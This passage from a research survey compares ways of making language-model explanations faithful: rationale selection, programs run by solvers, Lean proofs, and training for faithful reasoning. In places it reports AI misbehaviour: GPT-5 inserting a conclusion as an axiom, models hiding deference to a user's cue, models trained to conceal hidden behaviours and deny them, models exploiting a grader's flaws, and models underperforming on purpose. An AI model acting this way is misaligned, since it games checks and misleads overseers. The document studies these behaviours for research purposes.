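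A system could prevent additions like GPT-5's by accepting only the proof from the second call and attaching it to the original axioms itself. An altered premise has no such simple fix, because someone has to compare the English with the code. The judge in this study, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this reliably. In a hand check of 50 cases, the researchers found six errors it had missed, and it had also wrongly flagged translations that were logically equivalent to the correct one. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the change.

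Even a careful person would face hard decisions. The rule that connects Tokyo to the Olympics is not in the premises either, so by a strict standard the careful translation also contains an invented axiom. Kim and colleagues accept that added general knowledge is more ambiguous than an added conclusion. How much a translator may add depends on what the question's writer assumed, which no solver can determine.

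### What a proof checker certifies

The same gap has become a practical concern in mathematics, where AI systems now produce many proofs in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives the example of a slightly wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

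This error would be harmless, because nobody could prove the resulting statement. A slip that makes a theorem weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a proof may well exist and Lean will accept it.

Sometimes the Lean code states something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. The Lean code for OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also covers only part of what the papers claim. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim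 hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is all that a disproof needs. The six papers also contain broader results, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples.

A formal statement is hard to read when it rests on long definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Xena had not heard of anyone who had carefully checked all of them, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is reasonable evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, but much weaker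 evidence against errors that would make it easier to prove.

By contrast, hardly anyone needs to read the roughly 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a comparison tool confirmed that the theorem matches the statement already in Mathlib, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms would catch a trick like GPT-5's, because a conclusion added as an axiom would be a fourth axiom.

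The logic problems allow neither check, because they have no library statement to compare with and every premise has to be an axiom. Most questions people give a translator are like this, so someone has to compare each program with its question.

### Right answers from wrong programs

DeepSeek-R1's answer about the medals was right even though its translation was wrong. Lyu and colleagues collected ratings of Faithful Chain-of-Thought programs that gave correct answers, which show roughly how often this happens. At least three raters judged each program, including its English comments, and the majority decided. The raters were crowd workers with programming experience, except for robot planning, which the researchers rated themselves because they could not recruit people who knew PDDL. The table gives the results in per cent. Where a row doesn't add up to 100, the raters blamed the question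 or were confused in the remaining cases.

| Kind of question | Fully correct | Fault in the English | Fault in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot planning | 94.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | 92.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Family relations | 88.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Dates | 87.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 66.7 | 30.3 | 3.0 |

The raters made mistakes too. Lyu and colleagues rechecked the complaints in the three lowest rows and found that the program was correct in 8.3 per cent of cases for StrategyQA, 41.7 per cent for dates and 100 per cent for family relations. Some raters wrongly thought that the code misused a Python library for dates, and others objected that there was a better way to reach the answer. On family relations, they were reacting to ambiguities in the puzzles.

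The low score on StrategyQA therefore mostly stands, although it is imprecise. The 100 programs sampled for this type of task were split equally between sports, dates and StrategyQA, or about 33 each. With so few, the true share of fully correct programs could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent. Raters also agreed least on StrategyQA. The researchers report only on programs that raters wrongly rejected, so the number of faulty programs that raters approved is unknown.

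Almost all the faults that raters found in StrategyQA programs were in the English lines. On this task the model restates those lines as facts for the solver, so a false statement in them, such as the one about which countries Pakistan includes, becomes part of the program.

Software can catch some faults automatically, because each sub-question lists the earlier answers it depends on and the code should use exactly those. When Lyu and colleagues required this match on mathematics problems, and also banned circular dependencies, accuracy fell on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. So some of the programs that broke the rules had been helping the system reach right answers, even though their comments misdescribed the code.

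## The cost in accuracy and in range of tasks

A predictor receives only part of the text, which puts it at a disadvantage to a classifier that receives all of it. A solver also receives only part of the information in the question, but it makes no mistakes in arithmetic or search, so it can be more accurate than the language model alone.

A rough calculation shows when a program helps. Suppose a model that answers in words sets a problem up correctly with probability s and then works it through correctly with probability e. If it writes a program instead, it translates the problem correctly with probability t, and the solver does the rest without mistakes. Leaving lucky errors aside, the program is the better choice when

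t > s × e

A model usually sets up a problem correctly a little less often as a program than in words, because a program has to be exact about everything. Suppose the setup is right 95 per cent of the time in words and 90 per cent of the time as a program, and the solver runs programs without error. A model that then carries out the steps correctly 70 per cent of the time is right about 67 per cent of the time in words and 90 per cent with programs. A better model that carries them out correctly 98 per cent of the time reaches 93 per cent in words, so programs make it less accurate.

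In theory, a predictor that reads only selected excerpts can at most match the best predictor that reads the full text, provided the excerpts are chosen without access to the answer. In practice, selection sometimes helps by removing distracting text. For example, Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model, trained with human-marked rationales, scored slightly higher than full-text BERT on reading comprehension.

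### What selection costs

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH and two jointly trained systems with a BERT classifier that read the whole text. The scores are macro F1, which averages F1 over the labels. The score for each of the three systems comes from its best-scoring version, which makes all three look slightly better.

| Texts | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
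|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| News stories | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

FRESH loses most on the film-review sentences. They average 17 words, so keeping a fifth of one leaves three or four words. Full film reviews average 728 words, and keeping 30 per cent leaves more than 200, usually enough to make the reviewer's verdict clear. On the short sentences, FRESH scored 0.81 when it chose words by attention scores and 0.70 when it used gradients.

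Jacovi and Goldberg collected similar results, expressed as the percentage increase in error when a system uses only the text it selected.

| Texts | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 22.65 | 3.31 | 90.0 |
| News stories | 33.33 | 199.02 | 50.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 22.23 | 12.63 | 14.66 |
| Medical trials | 36.59 | 85.19 | 9.76 |
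| MultiRC | 31.43 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Film reviews (Movies) | 160.0 | – | 20.0 |

These percentages are increases in errors relative to the full-text model, so they can be large even when the score falls by less than 0.1. The 90 per cent for FRESH corresponds to the fall from 0.90 to 0.81 in the first table. If we treat F1 as accuracy, which is close enough here, the full-text model gets 10 sentences in 100 wrong and FRESH gets 19 wrong. The 160 per cent in the bottom row corresponds to a smaller fall, from 0.95 to 0.87. The percentage is higher only because the full-text model made so few errors.

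The table can't rank the methods either, because its figures come from different networks. Jacovi and Goldberg used published results where they could. They list an increase of 3.31 per cent for Bastings and colleagues' system on SST-2, but when Jain and colleagues rebuilt that system with BERT, it scored 0.60 against 0.90, four times the error. Some entries also disagree with the first table. The 0 per cent for FRESH on MultiRC would be about 3 per cent by Jain and colleagues' scores.

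Jacovi and Goldberg find it odd that selection should cost anything, since people can highlight the reasons for a decision without deciding any worse. Their explanation is that people decide on the full text, while the selector has to act as a summariser and is an imperfect one. (Their own predict-select-verify, which also decides on the full text, costs no accuracy.)

How much accuracy a system loses depends partly on how short the rationale must be. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, a 2022 survey, reports that the 2016 system performed similarly to full-text models while mostly keeping no more than 30 per cent of the text. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) note that models tend to lose accuracy as rationales become concise. They closed the gap to a full-text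 model by adding human-marked rationales for a quarter of the training examples. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, such annotations improved the 2016 system considerably on medical trials but made no difference on MultiRC.

A small loss in accuracy is not always a good sign, because a selector that encodes the answer in its choice of words loses hardly any accuracy, however little text it selects.

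### What a solver added in 2022 and 2023

The early results for programs were much more encouraging. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of prompting Codex, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Kind of question | Answer only | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 31.5 | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| Robot planning | 82.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
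| Dates | 51.3 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relations | 42.0 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Sports | 71.9 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 63.9 | 72.5 | 63.0 |

Lyu and colleagues found that programs were more accurate than chain-of-thought on nine of ten datasets, and concluded that interpretability need not reduce performance. Part of the advantage on mathematics came from chain-of-thought making mistakes on problems it was able to solve. When each method produced 40 attempts and took the most common answer, the gap on GSM8K shrank from 9 points to 2, while the gap on family relations grew to 26.

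To find out how much the solver contributed, the researchers had Codex write the same kind of program and then state the answer itself. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on dates and 19.4 on family relations. Accuracy on GSM8K was then about 21.5 per cent, barely more than Codex scored with no reasoning, so even though Codex could write a correct program, doing so hardly improved the answers it gave without the solver. On robot planning, accuracy rose by 2.9 points. Each action in the plan corresponds closely to one step in the program, so the solver had little left to do.

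StrategyQA went the other way. Programs scored 9.5 points below chain-of-thought and slightly below answering with no reasoning. Lyu and colleagues examined the questions that chain-of-thought got right and their own method got wrong:

- 29 per cent of the errors were faulty syntax, probably because Codex had met little Datalog in training.
- 17 per cent came from irrelevant sub-questions.
- 10 per cent came from wrongly recalled facts.
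- 10 per cent came from invalid reasoning from the facts to the answer.

A model with more practice in Datalog would make fewer syntax errors. The task is also an obstacle, because the hard part of many of its questions is knowing the facts, and a solver can't help with that.

These results are now history, and nobody without special access can repeat them, because OpenAI withdrew the Codex model in March 2023.

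### Programs and the models of 2025 and 2026

Language models have since become far better at working through problems in words (the quantity e in the calculation above). Whether programs still help depends on how much work remains after the model translates the problem into a program.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* tested GPT-4o, a capable model not trained to reason at length. On GSM8K, it scored 94.6 per cent when reasoning in words and 87.7 per cent with Python written without a worked example. When the numbers were replaced with very large ones, it did better with Prolog (78.0 per cent) than in words (69.1 per cent). The gap was largest on the Zebra puzzles from ZebraLogic. GPT-4o solved 8.9 per cent of the hard ones in words and 62.1 per cent with a declarative Python program, because these puzzles require repeatedly trying an arrangement, hitting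 a contradiction and backing up.

On EntailmentBank, where the task is to show how a conclusion follows from a set of ordinary English facts, the same model scored 81.8 per cent when it reasoned in words and 27.4 per cent with Prolog. The prompt probably explains some of the drop, because the Prolog version contained no worked example, and Prolog without an example also did poorly on the hard puzzles. But the facts in this dataset also depend on unstated rules, and a program that omits one of them can't prove the conclusion.

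#### Reasoning models

The most important comparison today is with reasoning models. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two non-reasoning models on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and Zebra puzzles. Each model either solved the problem directly or wrote a program in Python or for Z3, with up to five chances to repair a program that crashed or found no plan.

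The reasoning models did worse writing programs than solving problems directly in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task, as did the ordinary models in 4 of 8. (These add up to 16 of 24, but the paper's abstract gives 15.) Programs fared worst on trip planning, where every model did worse with them. On meeting planning, at least DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better with programs. Qwen2.5, the weakest of the six models, was better at writing programs than at solving problems directly, as one would expect if its reasoning was what limited it.

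Most of the faulty programs still ran. The researchers read a sample of 80 cases from Qwen3 and GPT-5 and found that most errors of meaning, including 95 per cent of Qwen3's, came from a constraint that the model had misstated, such as a wrong meeting time.

Programs did not hold up better on large problems, although many people had expected them to. The expectation was based on the fact that a program's length grows with the length of the question, while the number of possible answers grows much faster. In 10 of 12 combinations, accuracy with Python was less than half as high on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. A year later, Amonkar and colleagues found a milder decline with newer models. The share of correct programs fell from 70 per cent on the smallest third of problems to 51 per cent on the largest third for meeting planning, and from 90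 to 78 per cent for Zebra puzzles.

That later study also gives some idea of what the solver adds when the model has already solved the problem in its reasoning trace. When the trace contained a complete answer that the researchers could check, that answer was wrong only 2 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11 per cent for Qwen3.8 and 13 per cent for GPT-OSS. Programs that did their own search returned the same answer as the trace in 88 per cent of cases. Some programs gave no output, mostly because Qwen had called Z3 functions that don't exist. On problems of this size, a user who wanted only the right answer might have done as well by taking it from the trace.

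#### Where running the code still pays

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, reached a result that seems to contradict all this. They used 40 tasks such as long arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and integer programming, and six models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older GPT-4o-mini. They compared three procedures:

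| Procedure | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in words | 17.2% |
| The model writes code, then works out in words what the code would return | 17.4% |
| Python runs the same code | 48.8% |

The middle row separates the effect of writing the solution as code from the effect of running that code, which earlier comparisons had mixed together. Here, writing the solution as code made no detectable difference, and running it accounted for the whole gain. In 33.1 per cent of cases, Python got the right answer from code for which the model got the wrong answer, and the reverse happened in 1.6 per cent.

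The two studies test different skills. Scheduling problems describe a messy situation in prose, and the danger is that the model misreads it. Tong and colleagues' tasks are easy to state but laborious to carry out, and the researchers could make them harder by adding digits or enlarging tables. Three of their six models were also two years old, or nearly so, when the paper appeared. In the calculation, t is high and e is low, and programs have always done well under those conditions.

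Xu and colleagues, whose system picks a solver for each question, report results for both situations. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by the best of their text-only methods and by their solvers.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, solver | DeepSeek-V3.1, text | DeepSeek-V3.1, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 60.3 | 94.7 | 57.0 | 81.3 |
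| LogDed7 (putting things in order) | 74.4 | 95.6 | 64.4 | 57.7 |
| Patients and clinical trials | 78.0 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 68.0 |
| FOLIO (logic in natural sentences) | 76.0 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 52.0 |

With both models, solvers raised accuracy most on datasets with artificial sentences and lowered it on FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to ordinary English. Small models could hardly use a solver. On the mixture of datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.7 per cent with its best text-only method but 8.0 per cent with solvers, and training on GPT-4o's translations raised the solver score only to 41.0 per cent. A solver can therefore fail to help because the model is too weak to write the program or because it is strong enough to solve the problem without one.

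*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) covers a neighbouring field, proving properties of software. In its pipeline, a symbolic stage proposes candidate facts before any language model runs. On 323 problems that simpler checks could not settle, this stage helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve 36 more problems and GPT-OSS-20B solve 15 more. It made no difference to the number solved by GPT-OSS-120B, which found the same facts unaided.

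It makes sense to write a program only when it is likely to help. Stein and colleagues tested this approach on 30 sets of questions and averaged the results with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest scores. With the reasoning model o4-mini, their system scored up to 15.9 points higher than the comparison methods on sets where most questions suit an algorithm, and no worse on the others. The choice between program and prose affected whether the answer was right for about a quarter of all questions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system chose correctly on 65 per cent of those, somewhat better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

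They also found that when they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for a program in the usual way, more than half of its programs for algorithmic questions had the answer written into them. The model produced those answers itself, as it does in chain-of-thought, so a simple comparison of the two approaches is partly comparing chain-of-thought with itself.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which are better both at translating problems into programs and at reasoning. But for problems of ordinary size, it is no longer safe to assume, as it was in 2023, that a faithful program will also be the more accurate option.

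### Which tasks fit

Selection suits tasks whose evidence is in a few places. For example, one sentence of an encyclopedia article is often enough to check a claim. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a summary may not suit subject-verb agreement or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the second task, a single "not" or "some" can change the answer, so little is safe to leave out.

Programs suit questions whose rules someone can write down. The ideal case is 3-SAT, a puzzle in which variables must be switched on or off so that every three-part condition in a list holds. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored about 100 per cent on these puzzles, however tightly constrained, when it only had to translate them for a solver. The translation is nearly mechanical, and all the difficulty is in the search for a solution. Work on training models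 with solvers has stayed close to problems of this kind. *SAT-RL* (2026) covers logical reasoning with a fixed set of solvers and leaves open-ended language to later work.

On tasks that don't suit a solver, models can still produce something that looks like a program. Stein and colleagues show one that Gemini wrote to work out how many large things in a picture of coloured shapes are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball. The program's comments describe the picture and count the objects, and the code then sets `large_objects_in_front = 2` and `large_objects_behind = 1`. Python only added these two numbers, which was the wrong operation, and returned 3 instead of the correct answer, 1.

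Some tasks fit neither design, such as working out what a reference letter implies. In a version of an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, a student applying for a philosophy post receives this reference: "Mr Reed's English is excellent, he attended every class, and he was always polite to the staff." An experienced reader would find this damning because it never mentions his philosophy.

A selector can't highlight what a text leaves out. If it keeps only "excellent" and "polite" from a recommendation letter, the predictor can't infer that the letter never mentions philosophy, because the hidden part might mention it. Establishing the omission requires the full letter, so the rationale becomes the whole input.

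A translator could write this:

```python
praises_manners = True
praises_philosophy = False
answer = "weak" if praises_manners and not praises_philosophy else "strong"
```

The program runs, and its last line is a plausible rule. But the language model had already identified the omission in the letter and classified it as important before Python started. The rule also won't work for a letter that praises the philosophy so faintly that the praise amounts to criticism.

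### Explanations in ordinary language

Most of what people ask language models to do resembles the letter more than 3-SAT. Several groups have therefore kept the two stages but replaced the solver with a second language model and used ordinary language between the stages. In principle, the guarantee still holds as long as the second model receives only the text r.

The guarantee of faithfulness is worth much less when the second stage is a language model instead of a solver. The text passed to the second model can state the answer, in which case the first model has determined the answer and the second only copies it. The second model can also use what it learned in training. Suppose the question is whether a pear sinks in water, and the text falsely states that a pear has a density of 1.1 g/cm³. A Datalog engine would conclude that the pear sinks, but a language model might still answer that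 it floats, because it learned that in training. Its answer would then depend on the text only because the text mentions a pear, and a reader who took the stated density to be the reason would be wrong.

There is some evidence that this happens even with formal text. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had language models translate legal texts into logical formulas, then compared running the solver Z3 on the formulas with asking the same model to reason over them. The models' answers diverged from Z3's, yet for several models, reasoning over the formulas was the most accurate method tested. One likely reason is that the model uses the meanings of the names in the formulas, which Z3 ignores, to fill in what the translation left out. This improves accuracy, but the formulas no longer account for the answer.

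In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2021), Sarah Wiegreffe, Ana Marasović and Noah Smith examined a pipeline in which one model wrote a rationale in English and a second model predicted the label from it. They found that this works tolerably when the evidence is a passage in the text but is less reliable on tasks that require common sense, and they turned to models that produce the label and the rationale together. Such models do not guarantee that the label is based on the rationale, so the researchers had to test whether the two were at least connected inside the model. The later system of Viteri and colleagues lost little accuracy, but its design does not prevent the text from ending with the answer.

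In 2022, Antonia Creswell, Murray Shanahan and Irina Higgins proposed Selection-Inference, which separates the reasoning steps more strictly. One call to a language model picks a few of the statements given in the problem. A second call receives only those statements and derives a new one. The new statement is added to the list, and the cycle repeats. In the family puzzle, the first call might pick "Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter" and "Vincent is Dorothy's son", and the second would write "Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson".

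The model sees only a few statements when it derives each new one, and a reader can check every step. This is about as close as prose gets to a program. But the design can't ensure that a step uses all of those statements, or only them. As with any selector, the choice of statements is unexplained, and a selector that has already worked out the answer can steer the chain towards it.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model break a question into smaller ones and answer each in a separate context. The call that answers "What is the density of a pear?" doesn't receive the original question about sinking, so it can't adjust the density to suit a conclusion. The answers were more sensitive to changes in the written reasoning than with ordinary chain-of-thought, and the method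 kept part of chain-of-thought's gain in accuracy.

The guarantee here covers only the sub-answers. A final call combines them with the original question in view, so its formula is again p(y | x, r), and the model can ignore everything it has collected. A sub-question can also reveal the original question, as "Is a pear less dense than water?" does by rephrasing it.

#### Mixing code and prose

Another way to widen the range of tasks is to keep the program and let a language model handle the lines that no interpreter can run. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, Chain of Code. In the vegetable-counting problem, a program could call `is_vegetable("cauliflower")`, a function nobody has written. A language model would supply the result, and Python would do the counting.

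The guarantee then applies to each line separately. A reader can be sure how the sum was computed and can see where a model made a judgement. An ordinary program hides that judgement when the translator has sorted the vegetables in advance. But `is_vegetable` is a neural network and may not do what its name suggests, just as the `find` module did not find anything. How far to trust it depends on its input. If the model receives only one word, it can't tailor its answer to the total, but it can if it receives the whole question.

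Mathematical systems have moved further from the single program. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes the now common practice of alternating between prose and code, where the model plans in words, runs a calculation, reads the result and continues. The model can correct its work along the way, which the programs of 2022 did not allow. However, a mistake in the prose can enter the next block of code as a fixed number, which the interpreter will use like any other. To address this, the paper restricts prose to a short plan at the start and connects the blocks of code only through their outputs, so the interpreter executes more of the reasoning. The model still chooses each new block after reading the earlier results, and the code does not record the reason for that choice.

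#### Concept layers

Concept layers replace the sentence or program with a short list of scores. For a film review they might be 0.9 for "good acting" and 0.7 for "dull plot", and the last stage could be a weighted sum:

1.5 × 0.9 − 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.65

If the scores add up to a positive total, the label is positive. Anyone can check this step or change a score and see the effect, so the second stage is as easy to inspect as a solver. It also works on texts that nobody could turn into a program. The 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* describes two early versions built on rationales, EDUCE and ConRAT. EDUCE picks an excerpt for each concept, then checks whether the excerpt expresses that concept.

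The remaining difficulty is in the scores. A network computed the 0.9, and someone has to test whether it measures "good acting". Scores with many decimal places can also carry information that their names don't suggest, just as the position of a pixel can. The same review notes that a concept can even be the class label itself, such as "positive", in which case the layer explains nothing.

*Clarity* (2026) criticizes work on concept layers for often reporting accuracy, the number of concepts used, and a few attractive pictures without assessing whether the result is interpretable. It proposes a measure that also counts whether the chosen concepts are correct for each example.

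Bailleux and colleagues put a concept layer behind a selector, but the difficulty remains because their system's scores can still depend on words outside the selected span.

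## How the design compares with training for faithful explanations

Training a model to explain itself avoids most of the drawbacks of a two-stage system, because the model still reads the whole input and can answer any kind of question. But its answer doesn't have to come from the explanation, so researchers can only measure how well the two match.

### Two training studies

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose between "to be helpful" and "to take credit". Suppose it picks the first, but switches to the second when the sentence becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late". Its explanation should then mention "secretly". If the answer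 had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The training reward follows this rule:

reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

I is 1 if the inserted word changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the word. The word changes the answer in exactly half of the training examples, so a model gains nothing by always mentioning it or never mentioning it.

On new questions of the same kind, the correlation between I and M rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. A correlation of 0.54 means the two agree in roughly 77 per cent of cases, if the model mentions the word about half the time. When the hints were sentences such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" instead of single words, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.61. The paper reports the same two figures for a different kind of training, in which the model only learns to answer yes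 or no when asked whether the hint changed its answer, so one pair may be a mistake.

From the yes-or-no training, the models learned to detect which insertions had changed their answers, but when explaining an answer, they often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference. Their explanations included the word's influence only after the models were rewarded for mentioning it.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They added cues, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, then had a second language model read the reasoning and predict what the first would have answered without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that made this prediction correct. When the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote the reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the rewrite became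 a training example.

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model initially detected 12 per cent of the cases in which a cue had changed GPT-OSS-120B's answer. After GPT-OSS-120B was trained, the second model detected 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. In one case, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt added that the user thought it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that eating it was inconsiderate, stated that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered "no". It had also deferred to the user before training, but without making this visible to a reader.

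Some training studies use "faithful" in a different sense. For example, *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning steps that the supplied documents support. A model could get this reward even if those steps had no influence on its answer.

### A structural fact and an estimate

The guarantee of a two-stage system holds for every input, including untested kinds, whereas the 87 per cent is an estimate for cues like those in the experiment. On a broad set of exam questions, Hase and Potts found that the gains carried over well to persuasive cues that the model had not met in training, but not to dissuasive cues, which argue against an answer, for example by marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, a combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 34 to 72 per cent on persuasive cues but only from 53 to 57 on dissuasive ones. When the test used related questions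 instead of cues, even training on such questions improved the second model's predictions by only about 2 points.

Cheah and colleagues also found little transfer between kinds of influence. Llama trained on single words reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints about other people's opinions. Training it on hints did not help with single words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

Training can also raise a score without making the explanations more informative. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed each model's answer, and they did not update these records. They acknowledge that the trained model's answers may have drifted towards the old records, which would raise the correlation in this way. Doi and colleagues call their training examples "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful explanations are not available to train on.

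A small experiment shows how much can depend on the training data. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny language models on sums with one written step, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

(The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) The test of whether a model used the step was to replace the 18 with a random number and check whether the final answer changed to match. The models used the step when few of the written steps in the training data contained errors, but once errors passed a certain threshold, they learned to ignore it and compute the answer from the original sum. A solver in the second stage can't take this shortcut, whatever the training data contain, because it never receives the original sum.

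The comparison so far favours the two-stage design, but its guarantee is narrow. The design rules out direct effects of unselected words but not total effects, as the French and German film reviews showed. Readers usually want to know about total effects. Cheah and colleagues and Hase and Potts both train for explanations of these, because they change the input and rerun the whole model, but the resulting explanations can be wrong.

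### Which system the explanation describes

A two-stage system explains its own answers, not those of the model it replaces. A FRESH rationale explains the final classifier's label, but someone who wanted to know why the classifier that scored the words had labelled a review negative would learn almost nothing from it. The two classifiers may not agree on the label. Similarly, a program for the ticket problem explains why Python returned 42, but not what the language model would have answered by itself, or why.

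This is not a defect if the two-stage system makes the decisions, but it matters when an organisation already relies on a general model and wants to understand that model's behaviour.

Training for faithful explanations changes the original model less than this design does, but it still changes it. Hase and Potts report that accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far the answers had shifted. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) left the model under study unchanged and trained a copy to explain it. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", and trained the copy to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The copy was completely right in 83.4 per cent of cases, up from 8.9 per cent before training. A Llama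 model trained on the same task reached 58.1 per cent, which suggests that the copy benefited from its similarity to the model it was explaining.

The copy's report is still a prediction about another network. Li and colleagues advise validating such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Questions with no extract or program

Some questions are about the model's own tendencies, so no passage of the input contains the answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. One character always chose between flats, another between refrigerators. Each had random preferences about five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but never the preferences.

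The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the reports with weights estimated from the models' choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not given them.

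Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a language model describe behaviours it has learned. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as subtly promoting one country's interests, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator with ten guesses per model found the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the add-on and 53 per cent of the time with the next-best tool.

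The add-on's reports can be incomplete or false. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automated grader. With the add-on, it described 16 of 52 such habits, but never the underlying aim of pleasing the grader. In another test, 33.0 per cent of the reports from models that deliberately underperform described some form of underperforming, but so did 15.8 per cent of the reports from models that don't. An investigator could use these reports as leads. A select-then-predict system or a solver could not produce them, because the behaviour is in the model's weights, not in the text of any one question.

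### Where the unexplained part is

The translator is the only opaque part of a solver-executed system. A select-then-predict system has two opaque networks, but the words passed between them are visible. Researchers can therefore study the first stage of either system separately by changing a detail of the input and comparing the resulting rationales or programs. They can also restrict what the first stage receives, as Amonkar and colleagues did when they hid names and numbers from the translator.

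A model trained to give faithful explanations uses a single network to process the question, produce the answer and write the explanation. Any part of that network may affect the answer without affecting the explanation. When an explanation turns out to be wrong, nobody can trace the error to a particular component.

The boundary is worth much less, however, if the selector has already decided on the label or the translator has already solved the puzzle.

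### Learning to output a sufficient part of the input

Some designs combine training with selection. Bassan and colleagues, whose network outputs a label together with a selection, call their method *sufficient subset training*. The network gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and words that score at least 0.5 form the selection. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

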